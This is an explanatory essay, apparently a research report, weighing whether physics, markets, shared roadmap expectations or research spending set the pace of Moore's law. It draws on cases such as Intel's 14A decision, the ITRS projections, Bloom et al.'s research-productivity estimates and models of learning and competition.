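Expensive fabs do not hold back Moore's law as long as transistor counts rise faster than costs. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) made this argument, pointing out that the cost per transistor had fallen while fab costs rose.

The defence weakened in the following decade. According to EEJournal (2018), the price of a wafer slightly more than doubled between the 28- and 20-nanometre generations, so a customer who got twice as many transistors from each wafer would have saved nothing per transistor. Soft Machines dates the levelling-off in cost per transistor to the arrival of FinFETs in 2011, after which Intel also stretched its two-year cycle to three.

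In Bajarin's model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on N5 and roughly $11 on A16, the process that follows N2. Bajarin had to piece together much of the data and trusts the upward trend more than the exact figures. At those costs, the silicon for a chip with 80 billion transistors would go from about $430 to $880. A buyer who pays tens of thousands of dollars for an AI chip will accept another $450 if the chip does more work per watt. A phone processor with a quarter as many transistors would cost up to $110 more, which a phone maker can't easily ignore.

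Moore's 1965 paper was about the cost of a component. By that standard, Moore's law has ended for these large chips, although their transistor counts are still rising. Price-performance can still improve, because silicon is a small part of an AI chip's price and designers keep getting more operations out of each transistor.

### Steps that companies delayed or dropped

If money sets the pace, there should be improvements that engineers could have made but companies declined to pay for. Larger wafers are one example. Many manufacturing steps treat a whole wafer at once, so a larger wafer spreads their cost over more chips. Chipmakers moved to 300-millimetre wafers in the early 2000s for this reason, and the largest chipmakers planned to move to 450 millimetres next.

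Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2008 to aim for a 450-millimetre pilot line by 2012. Toolmakers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in the fab, mainly for those three customers. The customers would then have needed fewer machines, because each wafer had 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. Lithography would have gained little, since its machines print a wafer one small field at a time. ASML, the leading maker of those machines, suspended its 450-millimetre work in 2013, and the joint programme closed a few years later. Leading-edge fabs still use 300-millimetre wafers in late 2026. Of these cases, this one comes closest to Colwell's account, in which toolmakers stop investing because they doubt the orders will come.

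In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7-nanometre process indefinitely, and its largest customer, AMD, moved its 7-nanometre orders to TSMC. GlobalFoundries cited the cost and the small number of customers who wanted to move to the new process, and denied that it had technical problems. It has since stayed with older and more specialised processes.

Chipmakers have differed over when to adopt High-NA EUV, the latest form of extreme ultraviolet lithography. Its mirrors collect light from a wider angle than those of ordinary EUV machines, so it can print finer lines in a single pass. But a High-NA machine costs roughly twice as much as an ordinary one, and a foundry can often get the same pattern by exposing the wafer twice on equipment it already owns. For those reasons TSMC decided to wait, and said in 2025 that even its A14 process, due in 2028, would not use High-NA. Intel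 went ahead, and reported in July 2026 that it was using the machines in volume production for some of its Panther Lake laptop processors.

Intel's next process, 14A, is the best-documented case because the company explained its reasoning at the time. In July 2025 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that Intel's own products could earn a reasonable return on every process through 18A. But 14A had a higher capital cost, so Intel also needed a large outside customer, according to his remarks quoted in Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue*. Intel had no such customer. It warned in a regulatory filing, as CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell* reported, that it might "pause or discontinue" 14A and later processes unless it found one.

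In *Lip-Bu Tan: Steps in the Right Direction* (2025), a letter to employees sent the same day, Tan wrote that Intel had invested "too much, too soon" without enough demand. He cancelled projects in Germany and Poland, and tied spending on its 14A process to "confirmed customer commitments".

A year later Intel committed to making 14A chips in volume in 2028, a year earlier than planned, and raised its 2026 capital spending above $20 billion (台灣產經新聞網, 2026, *英特爾確認提前一年於2028年量產14A晶片*). In April 2026 Elon Musk had announced that Tesla and SpaceX would use 14A for AI chips. In November Intel signed its first outside customer for the 18A family (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). By then Intel had run out of factory capacity after cancelling fabs in three countries (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*).

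Other things besides orders changed that year. 14A had fewer defects than 18A at the same stage of development, and the US government had become a large shareholder in Intel. Still, Intel had said customers were the condition before it had them, so this is better evidence than an explanation given after the fact.

### How much computing customers want

The loop also depends on customers who will pay for better chips. In a 2002 article in IEEE Spectrum, Michael Bass of Hewlett-Packard and Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School predicted that fewer and fewer would. They applied Christensen's theory of disruption, in which products improve faster than customers' needs grow. Once a product is good enough for most buyers, they stop paying more for performance and start paying for convenience, reliability or a design that fits their use.

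They thought processors had reached that point. Windows XP ran well on a Pentium III, which was about half as fast as the newest Pentium 4, and most people used their computers for e-mail, documents and the web. Designers also couldn't use all the transistors available to them. According to the industry's 1997 roadmap, the number of transistors available on a chip was growing by about 60% a year, while the number designers could use was growing by only 20%. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows fourfold in five years.

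Bass and Christensen expected Moore's law to last at least another 15 years, because the top chipmakers would have little choice but to keep investing. They also thought that growth and profits would move to makers of customised chips, and phones proved them right about this shift. Asymco's *Who killed the Intel microprocessor* (2011) argued that mobile devices didn't need the fastest processors, which let their makers choose simpler designs from the British company ARM, at Intel's expense.

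AI has weakened the argument because AI companies buy computing differently from PC users. Someone who writes letters on a PC gains nothing from a second processor, or from one that is twice as fast. A company that trains and runs AI models buys chips by the thousand, so a chip that is twice as fast lets it buy half as many or do twice the work, and no speed is obviously enough.

Intel's results show both kinds of demand. In the third quarter of 2026, its data centre and AI revenue rose 78% from a year earlier, while PC group revenue fell 5%, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Bajarin thinks that without AI, rising transistor costs would have forced a pause at the leading edge, or at least a drastic slowdown. This is one analyst's judgment and can't be tested, but it fits what Intel said about 14A before the orders arrived.

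Chipmakers also invest ahead of demand, however. In 2002, when Intel's revenue was about 25% lower than two years before, the company put $10 billion into new capacity. "Capacity is strategy," its chairman, Andy Grove, told Fortune in *Intel's $10 Billion Gamble*. A fab takes years to build, so a company decides whether to build one based on the sales it expects when the fab opens.

### When fab costs outgrow the market

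Fabs can't take a growing share of the industry's income forever, even if demand is strong. In *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, Rupp and Selberherr (2010) compared this limit to the one Moore identified in 1975, when clever layout had used up the wasted space on a chip. They expected growth without economic limits to run out in the same way. Transistor counts would then rise more slowly, and the industry would reach the physical barrier some years later than it otherwise would.

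To illustrate this kind of economic limit with invented numbers, suppose a fab costs 2% of the industry's yearly sales, fab costs double every four years, and sales grow by 8% a year, doubling every nine years. After 24 years, a fab costs 20% of yearly sales. If companies refuse to spend a larger share, fab costs can then grow only as fast as sales, doubling every nine years.

If Moore's law and Rock's law both hold, the number of transistors on a chip quadruples each time the cost of a fab doubles. After the economic limit, quadrupling takes nine years instead of four, so transistor counts double every four and a half years instead of every two. If physics allows a thousand times more transistors, chips reach that number in 45 years instead of 20. The economic limit slows progress but does not stop it, and a new market can postpone the limit. Markov is sceptical of such limits for that reason.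 He remarks that the industry has tended to explain them away with new markets and a growing world economy.

### Physical limits expressed in dollars

Someone who thinks physics sets the pace can accept most of this and still disagree about the cause. Wafers became expensive around 20 nanometres largely because the available light could no longer print the pattern in one pass. Flat transistors leak current, so chipmakers need new transistor shapes, which make old machines obsolete. On this view, the price of a fab reflects how hard the physics has become, and a company unwilling to pay it is running into a physical limit.

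Physics explains the rising costs well, and much of the High-NA case, since nobody would pay for such a machine if light were easier to focus. It explains much less well why companies facing the same physics made different choices. TSMC and Samsung built the 7-nanometre generation that GlobalFoundries abandoned, and they had more customers to share the cost. Intel and TSMC could buy the same High-NA machines but disagreed about when they would be worth buying. Better defect figures may partly explain Intel's change of mind about 14A, but the capital cost that had worried Tan in 2025 remained. Physics explains the case of the 450-millimetre wafer least well, because the wafer required neither smaller transistors nor more finely focused light.

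But most of these decisions affected who made advanced chips, with little sign that they changed how soon the industry had them. TSMC was already producing 7-nanometre chips when GlobalFoundries withdrew, and it plans A14 for 2028, the same year as Intel's 14A. Colwell's mechanism works only if the last company at the frontier or the toolmakers lose confidence. That happened with larger wafers, which would have made chips cheaper without making transistors smaller, but it hasn't yet happened with a process generation.

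## The case that shared expectations set the pace

A company that starts building a chip factory depends on other companies' plans. By the time the factory opens, toolmakers must have delivered machines that print finer lines, chemical firms must have the right materials, and customers must have designed products for the new chips. Some historians and engineers think this dependence explains the steady pace of progress. Each firm aims for the date it expects the others to meet, and because they all expect the same date, they are ready at the same time. On this view, the two-year doubling is partly a convention, and the industry might have kept to a different rate if people had expected one.

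### Why everyone needs the same date

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a change to one often forces changes to others. A finer pattern needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings and inspection instruments, which come from different companies. The historian Cyrus Mody argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* that such companies depend on each other without seeing much of each other's work, so they need a common target. The need grew as chipmakers gave up long-range research. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor, which got results into products within months, and Intel left basic research to firms such as IBM and RCA. As other chipmakers followed, long-range research moved to toolmakers, universities and consortia, which had to know years ahead what to work on.

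Expectations could make an industry progress more slowly than it is able to. In an example with invented numbers, a toolmaker and a chipmaker each decide whether to prepare the next process generation in two years or three.

| | Toolmaker's profit | Chipmaker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both ready in two years | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Both ready in three years | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Only the toolmaker ready in two years | $2 billion | $6 billion |
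| Only the chipmaker ready in two years | $6 billion | $2 billion |

Both firms earn most at the faster pace. But if each expects the other to take three years, neither has reason to hurry, because hurrying alone would cut its profit from $7 billion to $2 billion. The chipmaker should hurry only if it sees at least a 56% chance that the tools will be ready. One reliable supplier can easily meet that threshold. But if the chipmaker needs six suppliers, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all six will be ready is only 53%, so it should wait. A public date that everyone believes in can raise those odds.

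A company that is late also loses ground to its rivals. In a 1996 interview quoted in Schaller's *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (1996), Moore said everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they didn't stay on the curve, "so it sort of drives itself".

Software companies relied on the same trend. Schaller reports a count by Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft in which Word grew from 27,000 lines of code in 1982 to about 2 million in the mid-1990s, and the programming language Basic grew from 4,000 lines to about half a million in 20 years. Those figures mean that Word doubled every 2.1 years and Basic every 2.9, so Word roughly kept pace with Moore's law and Basic grew more slowly, although Myhrvold thought software had outgrown it. Larger programs gave people a reason to buy the next PC, and software firms could write them because they expected that PC to exist.

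### How the forecast became a plan

Moore's forecast had little influence on anyone's plans at first. In 1967 Moore asked Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at Caltech, how small transistors could get. Mead calculated that almost everything about them would improve as they shrank, and he toured electronics companies, the military and universities to tell them so. According to *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, Mead collected an updated version of Moore's plot before each trip. Mead later said that Moore had given engineers "permission to believe" that the shrinking would continue. But Moore doubted that any company was planning around the forecast even in 1975. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, brought the plot to a wider public in 1977 with articles in Science and Scientific American.

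Japanese competition then made it dangerous to miss the expected pace. From 1976 to 1979, five Japanese electronics companies did joint research on chipmaking, and their government paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost. The next memory chip was to hold 64 kilobits, up from 16. American companies tried to build it with new techniques that would also prepare them for the next step, a 256-kilobit chip, and ran into delays. The Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three quarters of the world market for DRAM, the main kind of computer memory.

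Before this, a delay at a few American firms could have postponed a whole generation of memory chips, but now it let foreign rivals take the market. The American firms were late because they had tried to get a head start on the following generation, so they lost out by being too ambitious as well as too slow.

The plan became formal in 1992, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, drew up the first national technology roadmap. The 1994 edition covered the period to 2010, and, as Schaller notes, a central assumption was that Moore's law would continue. Trade associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the national roadmap became the ITRS.

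According to ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), the planners first drafted tables of the main quantities, such as line spacing and chip size, for every year up to 2009 and for selected years after that up to 2018. Groups of specialists used these tables to write chapters on topics such as lithography, wiring and packaging, and the planners checked for conflicts between the groups' figures. They counted a generation as in production only when one company was shipping more than 10,000 chips a month and a second company started within three months.

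The last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors came out in 2016, when only four companies still made chips at the leading edge and there were fewer plans to coordinate. The time between chip generations has since grown, as the expectations view would predict. But the slowdown began with Intel stretching its two-year cycle to three years before the roadmap ended, so the timing is weak evidence for that view.

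### Targets the industry beat, and targets it missed

The roadmaps allow a better test because they give numbers for specific years. If expectations set the pace, chips should have improved about as fast as the planners expected.

The industry printed finer lines sooner than the 1994 roadmap planned. The roadmap allowed three years for each generation, but memory makers went from the 350-nanometre generation in 1995 to the 130-nanometre one in 2002, covering three generations in seven years instead of nine. Doubling the number of transistors on the same area every two years gives a 32-fold increase over a decade, while doubling it every three years gives a tenfold increase.

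According to ITRS, companies often used the roadmap as a list of targets to reach ahead of schedule, so parts of it soon went out of date. Moore similarly recalled that once chipmakers saw they were all on a three-year cycle, they moved to two years to get slightly ahead of each other; The Technium quotes him as saying, "We changed the slope."

This acceleration is some of the best evidence that a shared schedule affected the pace, since it followed soon after the first roadmaps. But it came from companies trying to beat the published date, and booming PC sales in those years also gave them more money and more reason to hurry. The acceleration also shows that physics hadn't been setting the three-year pace.

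Clock speeds, by contrast, fell far short of the roadmap's projections. In Muehlhauser's interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories who had worked on the roadmap since 2005, compared old editions with the processors then on sale. The 2003 edition projected 22.9 gigahertz for 2013 and 33.4 gigahertz for 2015. The 2005 edition still projected 28.4 gigahertz for 2014, although Intel had cancelled its 4-gigahertz processor in 2004. The processors DeBenedictis found on sale ran at 4.0 gigahertz.

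The two figures from 2003 imply growth of 21% a year. Under Dennard scaling, with a new generation every three years, shrinking transistors alone would have raised clock speeds by about 12% a year, so designers would have needed other improvements to meet the target even if voltage had kept falling.

In 2007 the planners cut their projection for 2014 to 7.91 gigahertz, still twice the real figure. They explained in a footnote that clock speeds were slowing and that they now assumed an affordable limit of 200 watts per chip. PC makers had already been selling dual-core processors for two years. DeBenedictis believes customers forced the change by refusing chips that used more power. Muehlhauser had more often heard that chipmakers chose multiple cores as the quickest way to keep up the trend. On either account, the planners revised their numbers after the industry had moved to multiple cores.

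Judging the projections purely as forecasts is a little unfair, because the roadmaps also contained targets. A forecast is what someone thinks will happen, while a target is what has to happen for a plan to succeed. The planners extended past trends, worked out what engineers would need to achieve to stay on them, and marked in red the values that nobody yet knew how to reach in production. The cover of ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2003) states that the roadmap is for "technology assessment only" and disregards the commercial side of individual products. The projected clock speeds may have been closer to targets than forecasts. But a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true because people act on it, and they should be as able to act on a published target as on a forecast.

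Other numbers in the 2003 edition did much better.

| | Projected in 2003 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square centimetre, 2016 | 2,854 million | about 2,500 million (Nvidia's GP100); about 1,600 million (Intel's largest Xeon server chip of that year) |
| Length of a processor's transistor gates, 2016 | 9 nm | about 20 nm |
| Clock speed, 2015 | 33.4 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| Largest wafers in volume production, 2012 | 450 mm | 300 mm |

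The same planners set all four targets, and largely the same companies tried to meet them. Transistor density came within a factor of two of the target set 13 years earlier, because engineers could still pack transistors more closely. But shortening the gates as planned would have let too much current leak, and raising clock speeds as planned would have used too much power. The larger wafers failed mainly because toolmakers doubted that they would earn back the cost of new machines. Shared target dates could help companies coordinate, but only on steps that were feasible and profitable.

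### Whether there was a steady trend at all

Some critics think the regularity of computing progress is partly an illusion. Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law never described the industry accurately and so can't have driven it. In 1965 Moore was counting components on the chips with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was counting them on the most complex chips on the market. Later writers applied the law to processing power, then to the power of whole computers, and finally to the price of computing, often with a doubling time of 18 months that Moore never proposed.

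Moore also selected his data. From 1965 to 1968, engineers struggled to design useful products as complex as the factories could make. Moore left those years blank on the plot because no chip came close to the trend line, so later readers could easily mistake the line for an unbroken record.

Tuomi then checked the law against Intel's processors, which went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have put about 1.4 billion more transistors on the 2000 chip than it actually had. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, less than a quarter too many. The actual rate was one doubling every 2.04 years, so this part of the criticism refutes the popular 18-month version of the law but supports Moore's 1975 revision to two years.

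Progress between those endpoints was uneven, however. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Some of the later jumps came from putting memory on the processor chip. In 1998 Intel sold a 300-megahertz Celeron with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later it sold a new version with the same clock speed and 19 million transistors. The extra transistors were memory that had previously been on separate chips or left out.

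DeBenedictis went further in the interview with Muehlhauser, calling Moore's law a marketing phrase that the industry redefines to keep it true. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) describes the law more kindly, as a fluid idea that can't end because its definition changes with the industry.

These criticisms make it hard to believe that the law itself coordinated anyone, since an engineer can't design a machine to meet a slogan whose meaning changed between 1965 and 1995. But toolmakers worked to the roadmap, which gave sizes and dates, and manufacturing did improve more regularly than Intel's processors. Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future* estimates density from the closest spacing of wires and gates, and finds that it doubled every 2.2 years over the five generations up to 2002. The contrast fits the coordination argument quite well, because dozens of companies have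 to agree on when a new process will be ready, while Intel can decide by itself how many transistors to put in a Celeron.

### Whether the trend is inherent in the technology

Kelly takes nearly the opposite view in The Technium. He argues that transistors improve in almost every way as they get smaller, so any society that discovered them would see them improve exponentially, whether or not anyone plotted the trend. His main evidence is that several such trends began before people noticed them. The density of magnetic storage started its exponential rise in 1956, nine years before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves showing an exponential fall in the cost of reading DNA, reviewers said they knew of no evidence for such a fall.

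For computing, Kelly relies on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who plotted calculations per second per $1,000 from about 1900. The plot covers electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and no industry plan spanned all five. DeBenedictis dates the exponential trend to about 1935, using the economist William Nordhaus's data on the fastest machines of each period. Both dates are decades before the first roadmap, so a shared plan can't have started the trend, though it might have helped sustain it.

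A trend can outlast a technology if engineers keep switching to new ones. Each technology typically improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. If the next one is ready in time, the overlapping curves add up to something close to steady exponential growth. The move from faster clocks to multiple cores was one such switch, and it kept total performance rising for programs that could divide up their work. But a successor isn't guaranteed to be ready. Someone has to pay for it while the old technology is still selling well, and customers have to adopt it, so whether growth stays steady depends partly on money and plans.

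Kelly also asks why belief didn't do for solar panels and batteries what it supposedly did for chips. Investors would have wanted a solar panel that halved in price every two years, yet Kelly found no exponential improvement in either technology. The solar example is weaker now, because panel prices fell by about 90% in the 2010s, helped by subsidies and mass production, though halving every two years would have cut them by 97%. The comparison shows that belief alone isn't enough, but shared expectations could still have set the pace for chips. Shrinking a transistor makes it cheaper, faster and more efficient all at once, and a shared plan might matter only in a field with that much room to improve.

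Different rates of progress are harder to explain by expectations alone. The Technium gives a doubling time of 21 months for processor power and 16 months for memory density. Over ten years, processor power would grow 52-fold and memory density 181-fold, in the same industry and with the same investors. Kelly concludes that the gap comes from the technologies themselves. Mark Kryder, then the chief technical officer of the disk-drive maker Seagate, gave Kelly a simpler reason why so many doubling times are near two years. He said that a new product takes one or two years to design, test and sell, and that an engineering team can usually deliver about a twofold improvement in each round.

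The examples are also a biased sample, since Kelly looked for exponential trends and acknowledges that most technologies don't show them. More importantly, Kelly claims only that exponential progress is inevitable, and accepts that its speed depends on economic conditions. He imagines other civilizations whose chips double in power every month or every decade. The other explanations are therefore still needed to account for the rate on Earth.

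### Whether a firm could profit by going faster

If expectations alone had held the industry back, one ambitious company could have ignored them and made a fortune. As Kelly points out, "all it takes is one maverick" to overturn shared expectations.

The maverick chipmaker in the example fails because it has no tools. This may explain why companies were usually months rather than years ahead of each other, but it doesn't explain why the toolmakers were no faster. They may have been waiting for orders, or they may have been stuck on technical problems, as they were with extreme ultraviolet lithography. Chipmakers wanted it, but it entered volume production only around 2019, some 15 years later than the industry had first expected. Engineers spent much of that time trying to make the light source bright and reliable enough.

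In disk drives, one company's plan probably did slow the industry down. The Technium recounts that IBM set the pace from 1956 to 1991, increasing the density of its disks by about 25% a year. IBM owned the patents and earned high profits at that speed. In the 1980s, rivals began selling smaller disks whose density improved faster, and in 1990 IBM raised its own target to 60% a year, which over a decade gives a 110-fold gain instead of a ninefold one. By the late 1990s the industry was improving by more than 100% a year. Better read heads arrived in the same years, so the new target wasn't the only cause, but IBM had been comfortable with the old rate until competitors appeared.

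Makers of memory chips and processors faced more competition in the 1990s, when several companies could make the most advanced chips and tried to beat the published schedule. Fewer companies can make the most advanced chips now. If TSMC decides that a new generation can take three years, a customer who wants one sooner can turn only to Samsung or Intel.

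## Whether more money has bought faster progress

Suppose chipmakers had spent twice as much on research since the 1970s. People who credit physics, markets or expectations for the pace of progress disagree about whether chips would then have improved faster. Economists approach such questions by splitting progress into two factors:

rate of progress = research effort × research productivity

The rate of progress is research effort, roughly the number of people working on the problem, multiplied by research productivity, the progress each of them produces. For chips, that rate is about 35% a year, compounded continuously, which doubles the transistor count every two years.

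If physics sets the pace, researchers' productivity falls as each step gets harder, and adding more researchers helps little because they face the same obstacles. If markets set it, companies hire more researchers when they expect larger sales, so higher expected sales would have made chips improve faster. If expectations set it, companies hire enough researchers to meet the agreed date. A bigger budget would then make them surer of meeting that date but wouldn't bring it forward.

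### How many researchers it takes to double a chip

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired, since a budget that grows only as fast as salaries doesn't buy more research. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also did research unrelated to chips, so the team used the companies' patents to estimate how much of their spending to count.

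By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, while transistor counts kept doubling every two years. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18. This calculation uses an assumed constant growth rate of 35% a year instead of yearly measurements, so it leaves out the uneven progress that Tuomi found in Intel's processors.

The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Other reasonable ways of adding up the spending give factors between 8 and 26. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, mainly because Intel was a small start-up in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

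A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to treating steady exponential growth as the natural standard. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971 but took only 18 times as many researchers, so the gain per researcher, measured in transistors, was more than 100,000 times as large. Bloom and colleagues accept that their unit of progress is a convenient definition, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. Counting transistors changes what "harder" means, but the industry still needed 18 times as many researchers to keep to Moore's law.

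### What extra research would have bought

The same paper describes a simple model in which progress itself makes further progress harder:

rate of progress = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of technology (for chips, the transistor count), S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly research productivity falls as A rises. For chips, β is about 0.2, which is the 7% yearly fall in productivity divided by the 35% yearly growth in transistors. Each doubling of the transistor count lowers research productivity by 13%, so the next doubling needs 15% more researchers to take the same time.

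The model implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have doubled about ten times by 2014 instead of 21, and the last doubling would have taken more than seven years.

The model can also be used to estimate the effect of higher spending. Suppose the industry's research effort had been twice its actual level from a certain year on.

| Years after the increase | Transistors per chip, compared with the actual trend | Time to double |
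|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 1.0 years |
| 10 | 8 times as many | 1.5 years |
| 20 | 17 times as many | 1.7 years |
| Eventually | 32 times as many | 2.0 years |

With more research effort, progress would have been twice as fast at first and then slowed, because the industry would have reached the harder problems sooner. In the long run, the trend would have been as steep as before but ten years ahead. To keep the trend steeper for good, research effort would have had to grow faster every year.

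These results assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, which is doubtful. Two teams may duplicate each other's work, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. In an alternative version of the analysis, progress depends on S^0.75, where S is research effort, so doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 68% at first. Decades of data can't show which exponent is right, because effort and progress both grew steadily, so a smaller exponent fits just as well if productivity is assumed to fall more slowly.

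### Why each side can claim the result

People who think physics sets the pace can point to the falling productivity. An industry that needs 18 times as many people to achieve the same percentage gain is clearly working on harder problems, such as leakage and the wavelength of light.

Someone who favours markets can point out that chip research grew faster than research in the rest of the economy. Bloom and colleagues think demand is a plausible reason. Almost every industry uses computers, so better chips were worth the growing cost of developing them. Diminishing returns were also weaker in chips than elsewhere. The team's β, which measures how strongly returns diminish, is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy as a whole.

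Over four decades, research effort rose 18-fold and productivity fell 18-fold, so the rate of progress stayed steady. This would be consistent with companies hiring just enough people to stay on schedule, but in the model, steady growth in research budgets could produce the same trend without a schedule. If chips improve unusually fast for a few years, productivity falls faster too, and progress slows down again. The rate of progress settles at the growth rate of effort divided by β.

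The 18-fold rise is therefore good evidence that research was necessary for Moore's law to continue, but much weaker evidence about what more research would have achieved, because the industry never suddenly increased research by a large amount while everything else stayed the same.

### Progress from time and progress from production

Another way to ask the question is whether a technology improves with time or with use. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported in 1936 that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time a factory's total output of that model doubled. Economists call this pattern Wright's law and often attribute it to workers and managers finding better methods as they gain experience.

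Moore's law can be generalised in a similar way, as a claim that the cost of a technology falls by a regular percentage each year. With y for the cost of one unit, t for time, x for all the units ever made, and B, m and w for positive constants, the two laws are:

Moore's law: y = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: y = B × x^(−w)

If Wright's law is right, a government or a group of companies can lower costs sooner by ordering more, whereas under this form of Moore's law, costs fall on the same schedule however much anyone buys.

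*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both formulas on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors and computer memory, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each year, it fitted the formulas only to earlier data and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law did slightly better. With either formula, forecasts ten years ahead were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

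The results were so close because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose total output follows x = A × e^(gt), where A is now a constant and g is the growth rate. Solving for t and substituting the result into Moore's law gives Wright's law, with w = m/g. Devendra Sahal first noted this relation, and Nagy and colleagues found that it held closely across their data.

Suppose the cost of a transistor halves every two years while the total number ever made doubles every year. The fall in cost can then be described perfectly either as 50% every two years or as 29% with each doubling of the total.

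Moore's law, which ties cost to time, and Wright's law, which ties it to the total number of units ever made, would give different predictions if chip production stopped growing. If factories held their yearly output constant for ten years, the total ever made would grow only sixfold. Moore's law predicts that the cost would fall to 3% of its starting level, while Wright's law predicts a fall to only 41%. But chip production has grown for most of the industry's history, so its record contains few periods that could show which law is more accurate.

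Cause and effect can also run the other way. When chips get cheaper, people buy more of them, so falling costs and rising output would go together even if nobody learned anything from making chips.

### Wartime factories as an experiment

In the Second World War, the US armed forces ordered weapons because they needed them at the front, and price had much less influence than usual. Orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses these swings to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

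The researchers' examples include Ford's M-20 armoured car. Output reached 400 cars a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling. High monthly output therefore can't explain the whole improvement. Either growing experience or the passing of time could explain it, so the researchers needed many products with different production histories to tell the two apart.

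Researchers assembled three data sets and estimated, for each, how much of the fall in cost was associated with time alone and how much with experience, measured as the total number of units made so far.

| Data | Number of series | Average monthly fall | Share that went with time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 6.6% | 33% |
| Cost per unit of individual products | 523 | 0.8% | 60% |
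| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 0.8% | 54% |

The researchers concluded that experience and time mattered about equally. If the same held for chips, doubling the growth rate of total output would make costs fall about one and a half times as fast, so costs that had halved every two years would halve every 16 months.

The result may not apply to chips, however, because most wartime factories made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas chipmakers replace their products and processes every few years. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly data on research spending, so the effect they attributed to experience may have come partly from research that grew along with production. The effect varied greatly between products, and in the contract prices it disappeared when the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend. The hours-of-work data gave more stable results.

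Even so, this is some of the best evidence that demand can cause progress, because the orders came from a war rather than from falling prices. It also suggests that demand isn't the only cause, since a large share of the improvement came from something other than experience making each product.

### Intel with and without AMD

Competition can also change how much companies spend. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) models the market for PC processors, where Intel and its smaller rival AMD made 95% of sales.

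In the model, each firm sets a price and a research budget every quarter. A larger budget raises the chance that the firm's best chip moves up one step in quality. A firm that has fallen behind can improve more cheaply because it can learn from the leader. Customers already own a processor and decide each quarter whether to replace it or wait for a better and cheaper one.

The economists chose the model's parameters so that its prices, market shares and rates of innovation resembled the real ones from 1993 to 2004. When they removed AMD from the model, leaving Intel without a competitor, processor quality improved 4.2% faster, but prices rose by 50% and consumers were $12 billion a year worse off.

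Even as a monopolist, Intel would have had reason to improve its processors quickly. Processors don't wear out, so its new chips competed with the ones it had already sold. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an older machine, and customers would replace a working one only for something clearly better. Without AMD, Intel could have charged more for each upgrade, which would have made faster improvement more profitable.

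The results also show how much progress additional research money produces in the model. Goettler and Gordon calculated what a planner who cared about the combined benefit to consumers and firms would do.

| Who decides | Research spending per quarter | Quality steps gained per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 0.60 |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 0.62 |
| A planner | $6,672 million | 0.87 |

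The model's planner spends four times as much as Intel alone and gets 39% faster progress. On these estimates, the industry was spending far too little from society's point of view, and more money would have bought faster progress, but at a steeply rising price. The price rises so steeply partly because the model limits the best chip to one step of improvement per quarter, however much anyone spends.

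Competition has a small effect on the pace of innovation and can either slow it down or speed it up. If enough new customers had been entering the market, upgrades would have mattered less and the monopolist would have innovated more slowly than the two rivals. In the model, competition also speeds up innovation when customers care a lot about quality and little about price, which describes today's buyers of AI chips better than PC buyers of the 1990s.

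The data end in 2004, just as clock speeds stalled. The model doesn't treat physical obstacles separately, but includes their effect in its estimate of how much progress a dollar of research produces. It is more useful for showing that competition isn't always what makes firms move quickly than for predicting how much progress research money would produce at 2 nanometres.

### Intel's 10-nanometre process

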